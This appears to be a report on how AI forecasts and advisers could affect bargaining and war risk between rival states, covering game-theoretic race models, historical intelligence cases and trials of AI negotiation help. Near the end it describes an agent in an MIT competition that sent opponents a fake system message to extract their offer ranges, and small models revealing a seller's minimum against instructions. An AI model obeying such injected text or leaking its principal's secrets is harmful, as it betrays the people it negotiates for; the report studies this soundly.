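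States may also be unsure of their own strength. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026), in *Learning When to Fight*, model a state that can pay to find out in secret how strong it is, for example through weapons tests, before its rival makes an offer. If finding out is very expensive, the state doesn't do it, so both sides share the same uncertainty and peace holds. If it is cheap, the rival assumes the state has done it and chooses its offer accordingly, which leaves some risk of war. The risk is highest when the cost is moderate, because the rival then can't tell whether the state knows its own strength and may make an uninformed state an offer that suits an informed one.

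AI could make it much easier for states to estimate their relative power, for instance by simulating how a state's forces would perform. If making these estimates gradually goes from very hard to very easy, the risk of war could rise before it falls.

### When a close race becomes a reckless one

A race can be dangerous without a war, because a state in a hurry takes less care. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states competing to build a powerful military technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each has a research capability x, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s. The chance that state 1 wins is

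e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂)).

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. If m is zero, each state has an even chance of winning the race, and if m is extremely large, even the smallest lead in performance decides it. The winner then uses the technology, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where η measures the enmity between the two.

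Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three settings. In the no-information setting, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, and both choose the same level of safety. In the private setting, each state knows only its own capability, and a more capable state takes more care because it is probably far enough ahead to do so. In the public setting, each state knows both capabilities, and the gap between them determines how much care the states take.

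The effect of disclosure is easiest to see in a fully decisive race with η at 0.9. If both capabilities are public, a losing laggard still gets a payoff of a tenth of the leader's safety level, so it is willing to cut its own safety that far to win. The leader has to stay ahead of a laggard that does this, so its safety level can be at most the capability gap divided by 0.9. If capabilities are private, a state with capability x chooses a safety level of x / 1.9. The table shows the results when A has a capability of 1.4 and B is weaker by different amounts. A wins each time.

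| B's capability | Gap | Risk of disaster, private setting | Risk of disaster, public setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.1 | 26% | 89% |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 26% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 26% | 0% |

In the private setting, A takes the same care whether B is close or far behind, because it can't tell which is true. Disclosure lets A take more care if B is far behind, but leads it to take huge risks if B is close.

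The net effect depends partly on how often rivals are close in capability. If capabilities range from 0 to 3, the same formulas give an average risk of disaster of 27% when capabilities are public and 13% when they are private. Secrecy is safer in this case because it is dangerous mainly when both states are weak, and they are both weak less often than they are close.

Disclosure works better when luck matters more. A laggard that knows it is far behind gains little by cutting corners, so the leader has less to fear from it. Emery-Xu and colleagues use a parameter, m, that is higher when luck matters less. In their main illustration, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, the public setting is safer than the private one until m reaches 6, and riskier above that. At m = 6, a state in an even race that gives up a tenth of full safety raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 65%. The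 no-information setting, where neither state learns its own capability, is always at least as safe as the private one and often safer, so neither state would be worse off under it.

A forecast could also make a race more decisive by showing what it takes to win. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast fairly well when it would have a bomb. It spent enormous sums on the work and went ahead with the first test in 1945 despite earlier fears that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. An AI analyst that showed two governments exactly how much computing they needed to win could have a similar effect, even if neither learned anything about the other.

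The risk of disaster in the model rises if the loser's technology can also cause one, because each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own care. In the no-information setting with η at 0.9, giving both states equal influence over the outcome reduces the safety level they choose by up to 45%. This version seems closer to the situation with AI, since the country that comes second will still use its systems.

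Emery-Xu and colleagues leave out agreements between the states, but acknowledge that information could have a different effect if agreements were possible. They also treat the technology as a prize that one side wins, because they expect the rewards to be too large and sudden for the usual bargaining over shares. If the United States and China could agree on a minimum level of safety testing, learning that they were closely matched would be much less dangerous. Without such an agreement, the current estimates are worrying, because most put Chinese models three to ten months behind American ones, which would be a close race if a lead of a few months were enough to win.

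### A well-meaning adviser that does harm

An AI system can leave a state worse off even if it is accurate and aligned with the state's interests. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, October 2026) proves this with an example in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker doesn't know which, and chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The table shows what each side gets.

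| Attacker's choice | Payoffs if the defender is strong | Payoffs if the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | defender 0, attacker −2 | defender −10, attacker 3 |
| Minor attack | defender 2, attacker 1 | defender 2, attacker 2 |
| No attack | defender 3, attacker 2 | defender 3, attacker 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor attack and 1 from not attacking, so it chooses the minor attack. The defender then gets 2.

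Adding an AI that can publicly prove how strong the defender is leaves the defender much worse off on average, even though the AI is trying to help it. If the defender is strong, the AI reveals this, the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. But the attacker then knows that silence means weakness, and responds to it with a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. The defender's average payoff therefore falls from 2 to −3.5, because of the unravelling described earlier.

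Private advice can also hurt the side that receives it. In another of the paper's examples, the defender can guess which of two situations it is in or decline to guess. Without advice it declines, the attacker chooses a move that happens to suit the defender, and the defender gets a payoff of 3. If an AI privately tells the defender the answer, the attacker expects a well-informed opponent and switches moves. The defender then guesses correctly but gets only 2.

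The remedy in both cases is for the AI to commit to silence before it learns anything. That is difficult if the AI's owner can override the commitment, because a strong state's government would want to announce a favorable finding. Mattsson and colleagues built these examples to show that the harm is possible, so the examples provide little evidence of how common it is. The examples also assume that the attacker knows about the AI and trusts what it reveals, which a rival government might not.

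In another of their examples, a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the defender's average payoff is 0.5 whether everything or nothing is revealed, but 0.75 when only certain facts are. An AI analyst serving two rivals might likewise publish its estimate only when they are far apart in power, because disclosure calms them then. But once both rivals understood this rule, they would infer from silence that they were closely matched.

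### Cannons and missiles

Blainey's claim is hard to test because researchers can't easily measure what past governments privately believed. Another paper, *Learning When to Fight* (Tchaouchev, 2025), addresses this problem by studying a new weapon. By the 1440s, gunsmiths could make cannons that reliably broke through castle walls, but many European commanders still doubted that cannons could do this. In 1453 the Ottomans used up to 70 cannons to help capture Constantinople, which had some of the strongest walls in Europe. Refugees and other witnesses then spread detailed accounts of the siege across the continent, and these accounts reached nearby places sooner than distant ones.

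Tchaouchev collected records of 357 sieges between 1443 and 1463 and compared places by how expensive it was to travel to them from Constantinople. In the decade after the city fell in 1453, regions one standard deviation closer had about one fewer siege on average. The effect was strongest at first and faded later, as one would expect if the same news gradually reached distant places. Tchaouchev used historical evidence and further statistical tests to rule out the alternative explanation that nearby places stopped fighting each other to face the Ottomans.

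Cannons helped attackers, and defenders who understood what the guns could do were more willing to surrender on terms. At Bamburgh Castle in 1464, the besiegers displayed their artillery and threatened to execute a member of the garrison for every shot they had to fire. This is good evidence for Blainey in cases where both sides learn the same thing about a weapon that already exists. But nobody learned from the news from Constantinople that a neighbour would be much stronger the next year.

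The Cold War offers a closer parallel to an AI race. According to *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023), the United States knew so little about the Soviet Union in the late 1940s that its best maps of some regions dated from before the 1917 revolution. American agencies overestimated the number of Soviet bombers, and the fear of falling behind led senior officers to argue for a preventive war. Here bad information encouraged the kind of attack that an accurate forecast triggers in the two-year example.

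The "missile gap" came next. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The Corona spy satellites first worked in August 1960, after twelve failed attempts, according to the encyclopedia article *Satellites, Spy*. By 1961 the Americans knew that they were ahead, with 40 missiles to the Soviets' 4.

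Emery-Xu and colleagues take this as a case where secrecy drove a race between states that were far apart in capability. They argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented the American build-up by credibly revealing its real capabilities. But the Americans built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, most of them after learning the truth. They no longer feared being far behind, but they still wanted to be far ahead. The new estimate may also have made the Soviets more reckless. In October 1961, an American official publicly described the size of the American lead, and some historians think this helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the following year.

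The paper uses two other cases to argue that closely matched states race harder when they know how close they are. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States gave its own delayed programme a higher priority and launched a satellite about four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built its first nuclear bomb in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race. The comparison is rather weak, since South Africa's neighbours could hardly have built nuclear weapons even if they had known about the bombs.

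### What satellites changed

*Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) provides the broadest evidence that watching a rival can keep the peace. It compares pairs of states between 1950 and 2010 and finds that a pair was significantly less likely to have a military dispute with high casualties if either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites. The effect was strongest when both had them. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Early and Gartzke report that the effect remained after they accounted for power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

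They attribute the effect to the fact that satellites spy in the open. Unlike the clandestine capabilities described earlier, a satellite can keep working when everyone knows about it. A state massing troops therefore expects its rival to see them and is less likely to try a surprise attack. An advantage that both sides can see is also more likely to lead to concessions than to war.

Early and Gartzke could not assign satellites at random. The first states to have them were the nuclear superpowers, which had other strong reasons to avoid a major war with each other. Controlling for military power and alliances probably only partly accounts for those reasons. Their explanation also concerns surprise attacks more than bargaining over future power, so the result may not apply to an AI system that forecasts a rival's progress.

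Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 showed another limit. Shortly beforehand, Early and Gartzke wrote on the politics site Good Authority that satellites had made it impossible for Russia to hide its build-up. They thought losing surprise might give President Putin pause, but warned that satellites could not show why he was massing troops. Russia invaded anyway. One case does not overturn a statistical pattern, and Gartzke and Early argued during the war that satellites were still helping Ukraine's army prepare for Russian attacks. But seeing a rival's forces clearly does not prevent a war if its leader wants something the other side won't give.

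### Watching a rival build a bomb

Intelligence about nuclear programmes is the nearest historical equivalent to an estimate of a rival's future AI. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one state that can invest in a nuclear programme and another that gets imperfect information about its progress. If they don't make a deal, the second state waits and attacks only when the bomb seems imminent. It sometimes waits too long and the first state gets the bomb, and it sometimes attacks a programme that was further from a bomb than it seemed.

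Bas and Coe find that this matches the historical record. The progress of a nuclear programme, and foreign intelligence estimates of that progress, explain most of what happened between states seeking nuclear weapons and those that might have attacked them. The estimated time to completion is a better guide to when a preventive war will happen than the mere existence of a programme. An AI analyst would supply this kind of estimate.

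American intelligence on China's first bomb shows that such forecasts can be wrong. Officials in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking the Chinese programme. In late August 1964, American analysts judged that China would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year. It did so on 16 October. A forecast of an earlier test would have strengthened the case for an attack, though President Johnson might still have rejected it.

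Better monitoring could prevent some mistaken attacks, but Bas and Coe find that it may also encourage states to seek nuclear weapons. One possible reason is that a state with good intelligence can wait longer before attacking, which makes it safer for its rival to start a programme. Similarly, a government might begin a secret AI project because it expects its rival not to act until the project is nearly finished.

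### What decides the direction

Estimates of existing forces seem safer to share than forecasts of future ones. Satellites can count planes and missiles, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count, so two governments may reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power. They may not even know the state of their own forces, since a rival could have secretly broken into their networks. An estimate that corrected such mistakes could prevent a war that both sides expected to win. But the most valuable estimates of AI are forecasts of what a rival will be able to do next year, and these forecasts can prompt an attack.

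The effect of disclosure also depends on how far apart the rivals are. If one is several years behind, showing this to both should reduce the pressure to cut corners. If the gap is a few months and a small lead could decide the outcome, disclosure could increase that pressure. But if the gap is widening, a laggard that gives up on winning the race may still attack to stop the leader. Disclosure is therefore most reassuring when one side is far behind and both believe the laggard will remain secure.

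Who receives the estimate also matters. Suppose A's chance of winning a war will rise to 0.9 next year. If only A sees the forecast, it can keep quiet, and B, still expecting even odds, has no reason to attack. If only B sees it, B attacks before A knows it needs to offer anything. If both see it, they can at least look for terms that would remove the reason for war, such as the technology sharing described earlier.

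Better estimates alone did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from building more missiles. In 1972, eleven years after the missile gap disappeared, the two countries agreed to cap their numbers of missile launchers and to use satellites to check compliance. Satellite images had already shown each side what the other had, but the agreement gave both a reason to stop adding launchers.

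Forecasts may also affect when states agree to a limit. In later work on nuclear programmes, Bas and Coe find that deals are most likely when a programme has barely begun or seems close to success. The late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early deal and keep building. A reliable forecast of when advanced AI will arrive could similarly encourage a government to hold out for better terms, while making its rival more likely to attack.

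The United States and China could try to reduce that danger by agreeing how to handle a forecast before they commission it. Both governments could receive it at the same time, during talks in which their negotiators already had permission to trade limits on training, shared technology and inspections. If B's military received it first, A might have no time to make an offer.

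## Can AI help divide stakes that seem indivisible?

Negotiators can trade training limits for shared technology or inspections only if both sides can end up with something worth having. Many people expect the race for superintelligence to be winner-take-all. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They think a race would be profoundly dangerous, but agree that at most one side could win it. They add that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the anarchy between states with a hierarchy.

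### What the winner would win

The case for an all-or-nothing prize rests mainly on the decisive strategic advantage discussed earlier. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which opposes a race, people who favour one think that this prospect makes racing inevitable and may make attempts at cooperation dangerously naive. Some formal models start from a similar assumption. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the first player to deploy AGI gets

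(1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I,

where V is the value of AGI, π is the chance that it is safely aligned, D is the damage if it isn't, I is the cost of building it, and S is the share that goes to whoever comes second. The paper takes S to be about zero. Suppose V is 100 and π is 0.9. Success is then worth 90 on average to the winner and nothing to the loser. If S were 0.3, it would be worth 63 to the winner and 27 to the loser, so the difference between coming first and second would fall from 90 to 36.

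S may not be zero. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a very advanced system might overpower rivals who had today's AI but not rivals who were only slightly behind. The winner might therefore need a long lead, which is hard to build while foreign governments can steal models.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the winner's advantage vary from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In a simplified case, two equal states each have an even chance of coming first if both pause, but a state that races alone is sure to come first. If the winner takes everything, neither state will break the pause as long as a catastrophe would be at least 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. If the loser keeps 0.3, that threshold falls to 1.3. A more divisible prize therefore makes restraint easier even before the states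 negotiate over shares.

"Winning AI" also covers several things, some much easier to divide than others. Income is the easiest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could agree in advance to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits, whoever wins. It argues that they would value a guaranteed 20% of power and resources more than a 20% chance of having everything. For example, if the value of a share is its square root, a guaranteed 20% is worth about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2. But the two countries would have to bind themselves early, because the winner would no longer have a reason to share.

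Control of the technology is harder to divide, but unlike with land, two countries can each have a copy of the same model and run it. If they built a system together, they could require a key from each government to start a training run or release a model. This would give each a veto, which is not quite the same as half the control, and a deadlock could be dangerous in an emergency.

Both countries can also have military security if each keeps a deterrent that the other can't destroy, but they can't both have military supremacy. So whether this part of the prize can be divided depends on whether their leaders want security or supremacy.

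Influence over the values that AI systems follow may be the hardest stake to divide. Each country could train its own systems for its own citizens, much as German princes after 1555 could choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories. But a single system that dominated the world would need one answer to questions such as whether to help people organise against their government. A compromise between the American and Chinese answers might satisfy neither side.

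### Buying, taking turns and drawing lots

Fearon suggested payments and lotteries for stakes that are hard to divide, and both have precedents. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. In 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, but the two countries went to war anyway. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without fighting.

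Taking turns can be harder. The dispute over the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian war of 1870, and Fearon supposes that nobody thought of letting the rival candidates alternate. Alternating would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home.

Powell argues that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. Suppose A and B both want something they can't split, A would win a war over it with probability 0.6, and the war would destroy a fifth of its value. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. A lottery with the same odds, like the one suggested earlier for AI delegates, is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so both would rather agree to it than fight, even though the stake stays undivided.

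Powell compares this to a contract dispute in which both parties choose arbitration because it is cheaper than going to court. Arbitration is of little use if the loser can sue anyway. Similarly, if A loses the draw, it gets nothing, but a war is still worth 0.48 to it, so it fights. Powell concludes that the real obstacle is a commitment problem, so a way of enforcing promises would help here too.

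Compensation could also give the loser a reason to accept the result. If A lost, it would not gain by fighting as long as it received other things worth at least 0.48. If B lost, it would need at least 0.32. This might work for a throne or an island, but a winner that gained superintelligence might soon be strong enough to stop compensating the loser.

Powell's argument also assumes that both sides agree on each side's chance of winning a war. If they don't, they may find it as hard to agree on the lottery as on a share. A lottery is also less attractive to a risk-averse state. If a state values a share at the square root of its size, for example, it would accept a sure 36% of the prize instead of a 60% chance of all of it. Lotteries therefore make the most sense for whatever is left once the two sides have divided everything they can.

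### Stakes that politics makes indivisible

Other political scientists put more weight on what people believe about a stake. Hassner (2006), in *The Path to Intractability*, asks why states often fail to settle old disputes over land of little strategic or economic value. He argues that as a dispute ages, people increasingly see the territory as a single whole with clear boundaries and find it harder to accept a substitute.

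In *Uncommon Ground* (2006), Stacie Goddard emphasises how politicians justify their claims. They do so in ways that win support, but some justifications leave them unable to recognise that the other side has a legitimate claim too. Goddard argues that Ulster came to seem indivisible in this way during the struggle over Irish self-rule, and that this outcome was not inevitable.

Powell replies that such beliefs may explain why states bargain hard but not why they fight, since a lottery would still be better for both than fighting. This holds if leaders care only about the expected payoff. But a leader who has called a territory sacred can hardly tell voters that the country lost it in a lottery, and a computer's proof that the lottery was fair wouldn't help much. Fearon would probably accept this, since he blames domestic politics for most apparent indivisibility.

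These beliefs can change. In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, the anthropologist Sosis points out that from 1972 Israeli governments proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel, yet in 2005 Israel removed its settlers from Gaza. He argues that believers need to keep the idea of a sacred land whole, but that the idea often bears little resemblance to the physical land, which leaves room to negotiate. He also cites research showing that symbolic concessions such as apologies can matter a great deal despite having little economic value. The political scientist Monica Toft is more cautious, arguing that a stake people have made indivisible may be just as hard to divide as one that is indivisible by nature.

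The AI rivalry is still young, and Hassner thinks that perceptions at the start of a dispute help predict how hard it will be to resolve. Nobody agrees on what would count as winning, which could be useful, because two governments could divide chips, research and income while each told its public that it was leading. Slogans about a single winner make this harder, because a president who has repeated them to voters will struggle to defend a treaty that leaves the country a close second.

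### A trade across four issues

When a dispute covers several issues, the two sides can often do better than splitting each one down the middle. Suppose A is ahead in AI and B is behind, and they disagree about four things:

- **Compute limits:** A wants to cap B's training runs at half the size of its own, while B wants equal caps.
- **Chip access:** B wants to buy A's chips freely, while A wants to keep its export controls.
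- **Inspection rights:** A wants its inspectors to visit B's data centres at short notice, while B wants to admit them only by appointment.
- **Medical benefits:** Each wants first call on the drugs from a joint research project.

Each side divides 100 points among the issues to show how much it cares about getting its way on each. The last column is a false report that B might submit instead of its true points.

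| Issue | A's points | B's points | B's false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limits | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Chip access | 10 | 45 | 11 |
| Inspection rights | 45 | 15 | 43 |
| Medical benefits | 15 | 20 | 16 |

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor's adjusted winner procedure first gives each issue to the side that put more points on it. If both are honest, A gets its way on compute limits and inspections, worth 75 points to it, and B on chips and medicine, worth 65. The procedure then moves part of A's winnings to B until their scores are equal. It starts with the issue where A's points are the smallest multiple of B's, because that costs A least for each point B gains. For compute limits the ratio is 30/20, or 1.5, and for inspections it is 45/15, or 3. If A keeps a fraction x of compute limits, the scores are equal when

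45 + 30x = 65 + 20(1 − x),

so x = 0.8. The cap on B's training runs moves a fifth of the way towards B's position, to 60% of the size of A's. Each side scores 69, compared with 50 if they had split every issue equally.

Pacuit, Parikh and Salame show in *Some Results on Adjusted Winner* that both sides gain more as their priorities diverge, and that each gets exactly 50 points only if they submit identical lists. Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) prove in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* that Adjusted Winner is the only procedure that always gives both sides equal scores, leaves no way to help one side without hurting the other, and splits at most one issue. This last property is useful when stakes are hard to divide, but the two sides can't know beforehand which issue they will have to split.

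Aziz and colleagues add that the agreement between Israel and Egypt under President Carter was close to what the procedure would have predicted. That is encouraging, though researchers had to estimate the two countries' points afterward.

Some benefits don't need to be divided. If the joint project can make enough of each drug for both countries, A and B can each get the full value of the medical benefits. The procedure would then set the cap on B's training runs at 75% of A's, and each side would score 75. In another example, from Pacuit and colleagues, two people value the first part of each good more than the rest, so sharing every good raises their scores from 60 to 76.

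A score above 50 doesn't guarantee that a state will sign, because the procedure ignores bargaining power. If A expected the equivalent of 72 points from racing, it would reject a deal worth 69. The two sides could then let A keep nine-tenths of compute limits instead of eight-tenths, which in the original example would give A 72 points and B 67. They would have to negotiate that adjustment themselves.

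### Why the procedure invites false reports

If B knows A's points, it can submit the false report in the table, which nearly copies them. B still gets its way on chips and medicine, but it appears to care little about either, so the procedure compensates it with four-fifths of compute limits. B scores 81 by its true points, while A scores 51. Aziz and colleagues prove that almost copying an honest opponent's points is close to the best a side can do, and that it leaves the opponent with about half of its own points.

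If A tries the same trick on B, both can lose. Suppose A reports 21 points for compute limits, 43 for chips, 17 for inspections and 19 for medicine, and B also misreports. A then wins chips and medicine, B wins inspections and most of compute limits, and each scores only about 31 by its true points. Pacuit and colleagues call honesty the only safe policy, because an honest side always gets at least 50 points.

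Lies do less damage if each side's report is the best response to the other's. Aziz and colleagues show that such pairs of reports always exist under a suitable tie-breaking rule, and that they achieve at least three-quarters of the best possible total value. But two governments negotiating for the first time may not find such a pair. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, no known procedure guarantees truthful reports together with equal scores, efficiency and no envy between the sides.

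Keeping each side's points secret makes copying harder, but an AI analyst could undo some of that protection by working out A's priorities from its speeches, budgets and past negotiations. An adviser could use this skill to find good trades, or to advise B on how to lie about its own priorities.

### What AI could add

AI would help most when the value of one issue depends on how another is settled, so that negotiators can't just add up the points for each. A might lose only 10 points from free chip sales if its inspectors can see how B uses the chips, but 40 if they can't. Twenty issues with five possible settings each make about 95 trillion packages, and with many such connections, negotiators could no longer find the best package by simply ranking the issues. An AI system could search for promising packages and ask negotiators to choose between two at a time, which may reveal connections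 that a list of points would miss. It might also find that defence officials and trade officials in the same government want different things, and someone would have to settle that disagreement before the government could give a useful answer.

AI could also help design joint projects that divide different benefits in different ways. In a medical project, for example, country A might supply 70% of the computing and receive 70% of the income. Each government would hold one of the two keys needed to release a model, and both would receive the drugs. An AI adviser could simulate thousands of outcomes to find terms under which neither side would gain by leaving. It could also suggest symbolic terms, such as equal billing or a headquarters in a neutral country, though it would need to understand why these mattered to people who would reject a cash offer.

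AI could not make a leader accept a lottery over national survival. Even if the lottery offered the same odds as a war without the destruction, a leader might prefer to fight in the hope of improving those odds. The loser would also depend on the winner's mercy, which no calculation can guarantee. Negotiators would probably do better to let both countries keep a secure deterrent, so that neither's survival is part of the bargain, and use AI to look for trades in everything else.

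## Do people negotiate better with AI help?

An AI adviser that finds a good trade is useful only if negotiators take its advice and the other side accepts the trade. Researchers have begun to test this, mostly on people recruited online and paid a few dollars.

AI help can increase one side's share of a deal or the deal's value to both sides combined, and which it does matters as much as whether it works. In the first example in this report, both states prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to a war. If an adviser gets A 0.65 instead of 0.6, B loses what A gains and the risk of war is no lower. If the adviser finds a trade that suits both states, their joint value rises and agreement becomes more attractive relative to fighting. The best evidence on whether AI help reduces bargaining failure would be a change in how often the two sides agree, but few trials are large enough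 to detect one.

### Coaching before a negotiation

ACE is a coaching system from Columbia University that looks for the negotiating mistakes that business-school instructors correct. Shea, Kallala and colleagues (2024) tested it by having 374 Americans negotiate twice as the buyer against a chatbot based on GPT-4, first over a used car and then over a summer sublet. Between rounds, one group got feedback from ACE, another got feedback from GPT-4 without ACE's rules, and a third got none. In the second round, the ACE group paid $7,528 on average, about 4% less than the $7,827 paid by the group without feedback. The ACE group improved by 0.38 standard deviations from the first round to the second, while the other two groups hardly changed.

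The buyers' savings came entirely at the seller's expense. ACE tells buyers to open at no more than 90% of their target price and to keep their next few offers below the midpoint of the remaining gap. Two rivals who both followed this advice would start further apart and might not reach a deal. The trial couldn't show whether that happens, because each negotiation ran until the two sides agreed. The chatbot also conceded easily, and Shea and colleagues had to give it a false limit at first to keep it from falling back to its real one too quickly.

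Other trials of coaching measured how people felt instead of the deals they reached. For *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025), Duddu, Min and colleagues asked 267 people to prepare for a difficult conversation at work, such as asking a hostile boss for time off. Some used Trucey, a coach built on GPT-4.1, some used ordinary ChatGPT, and some read a handbook. Trucey reduced fear by about 0.23 standard deviations more than ChatGPT did. But people found the handbook easier to use than either AI system, and it made them feel more empowered. In interviews, people said the AI's advice came in pieces, whereas they could go back over the whole handbook at their own pace.

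*NegotiAge* (Ramirez‐Zohfeld, Murawski and colleagues, 2026) tested a training programme with a gentler aim than ACE, for people who look after relatives with dementia. It gave 125 carers short videos and practice with avatars that chose from more than 1,000 prepared lines rather than using a language model. A month later, the carers' average score on a standard scale of burden had fallen from 37.8 to 34.6, and those who had used the training tried less often to force their own way in a conflict. That change is arguably closer to what rival states need than tougher haggling. However, every carer got at least one exercise, so the trial had no untrained comparison group, and some carers might have felt better after a month anyway.

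### Advice during a negotiation

The most useful comparison of different kinds of AI help comes from a trading game. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) put 243 people into groups of three and gave them coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. On each turn one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or refused. Each group's score was its total gain as a share of the largest total gain possible.

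Each group played three games, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash helped in a different way in each. In one game the AI suggested a move, in another it commented on the move the player was planning, and in the third it could make the move for the player. Players could ignore the help on any turn.

| Help available | Share of possible joint gain | Change from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | – |
| Adviser that suggests moves | 54.3% | +0.6 points |
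| Coach that comments on plans | 56.3% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate that makes moves | 62.1% | +8.4 points |

Only the delegate had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.033), and it was no longer significant after correcting for three comparisons (p = 0.10). The groups without AI came from an earlier study, so players were not randomly assigned to negotiate with or without AI help.

All three kinds of help used the same model, so the model's ability can't explain the difference. Trades that players proposed with the adviser's help created about 20% more joint value than trades proposed by hand. But players often changed or ignored the adviser's suggestions and went back to cautious swaps that looked fair, such as one chip for one chip. Time pressure probably made this worse, because the model took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to reply. Players still liked the adviser best, with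 44% saying they would want it in future, compared with 19% for the delegate.

A government would have weeks to consider a suggestion, but several ministries could also weaken it in that time. An AI adviser might therefore make no difference to the talks even if it found the right package of chip sales and inspections.

*Why AI Gives Negotiators 48% Better Outcomes (Even Without Trust)*, from the podcast AI meets Negotiation Expertise, reports much larger gains from advice in an experiment where 120 experienced negotiators took part in simulated business deals. When only one side had a language model, buyers who had it got 48.2% more value than their counterparts, and sellers who had it got 40.6% more. When both sides had one, joint gains were 84.4% higher than in negotiations without AI.

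The podcast's figures come from its own research, and the last one, an 84.4% rise in joint gains, is hard to reconcile with the chip game. A rise that large is possible only if pairs without AI were getting less than 1/1.844, or 54%, of the available gains. That would be a poor result for experienced negotiators, unless the task was unusually hard or many pairs gained nothing.

Larger trials may show which result is typical. The Program on Negotiation's *PON AI Summit* describes an experiment by Harang Ju in which pairs of people negotiate while an AI suggests messages, some warm and some dominant. *AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) registers a trial on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, in which buyers approach real sellers 2,000 times. These sellers can stop replying, so the trial could show whether AI help puts the other side off.

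### AI delegates against each other

The largest test of AI delegates is a competition run by Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). People from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held over 180,000 negotiations with each other, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). The tasks ranged from agreeing on a single price to settling a contract with several issues.

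Warm agents, which were friendly and showed an understanding of the other side's needs, did better on every main measure, reaching more deals, getting more value and leaving their counterparts more satisfied. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves, but they tended to have longer conversations, which more often ended without a deal. One agent, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to win by ruthless tactics and disregard fairness, and other agents walked away from it so often that it gained little value. "Therapist 2.0" built rapport first, then used what it had learned to press for the best terms, and did well for both itself and its counterparts.

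This is some of the best evidence that AI help can affect the rate of agreement, but people who wrote warm instructions may have written better instructions in other ways too. The agents also met only once and had no past grievances, while Washington and Beijing have many. Warmth is easy to show whether A is weak or strong, so B can't use it to judge A's strength, though it might keep B negotiating long enough to find out by other means.

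Two of the most successful tactics would not work for a human negotiator. The overall winner, "NegoMate", wrote a full analysis before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, covering its goals, the importance of each issue and when it should walk away. It hid this analysis from its opponents. Human negotiators know they should prepare like this, but they rarely have time to do it so thoroughly before every negotiation.

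The other tactic was prompt injection, or hiding instructions to an AI in text that it reads. An agent called "Inject+Voss" sent its opponents what looked like a system message, which asked them to list their offers from opening to final and promised that Inject+Voss wouldn't see the answers. Many opponents complied. If one later asked for more than it had said it would accept, the agent replied, "how am I supposed to do that?" Inject+Voss claimed a lot of value but ranked in the bottom 12% for how satisfied its opponents were.

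Some AI delegates gave away their secrets without being tricked. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) simulated a house sale in which the seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to about $235,000. Human pairs settled near $230,000. Three small OpenAI models often revealed the seller's minimum early, against their instructions. Two of the small models in the test tended to settle at about $225,000 whichever side they were on, a price that leaves the seller no better off than having no deal. Today's models are far more capable, but developers have not eliminated prompt injection.

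For states, a leak would have mixed effects. In the private-information example, there would be no war if B tricked A's delegate into revealing whether A was weak or strong. But a weak A would lose any chance of bluffing, so it would have good reason not to tell its delegate the truth. It could give the delegate a false minimum of 0.8 and let B extract that number. Once B suspected this, it would stop believing what it extracted.

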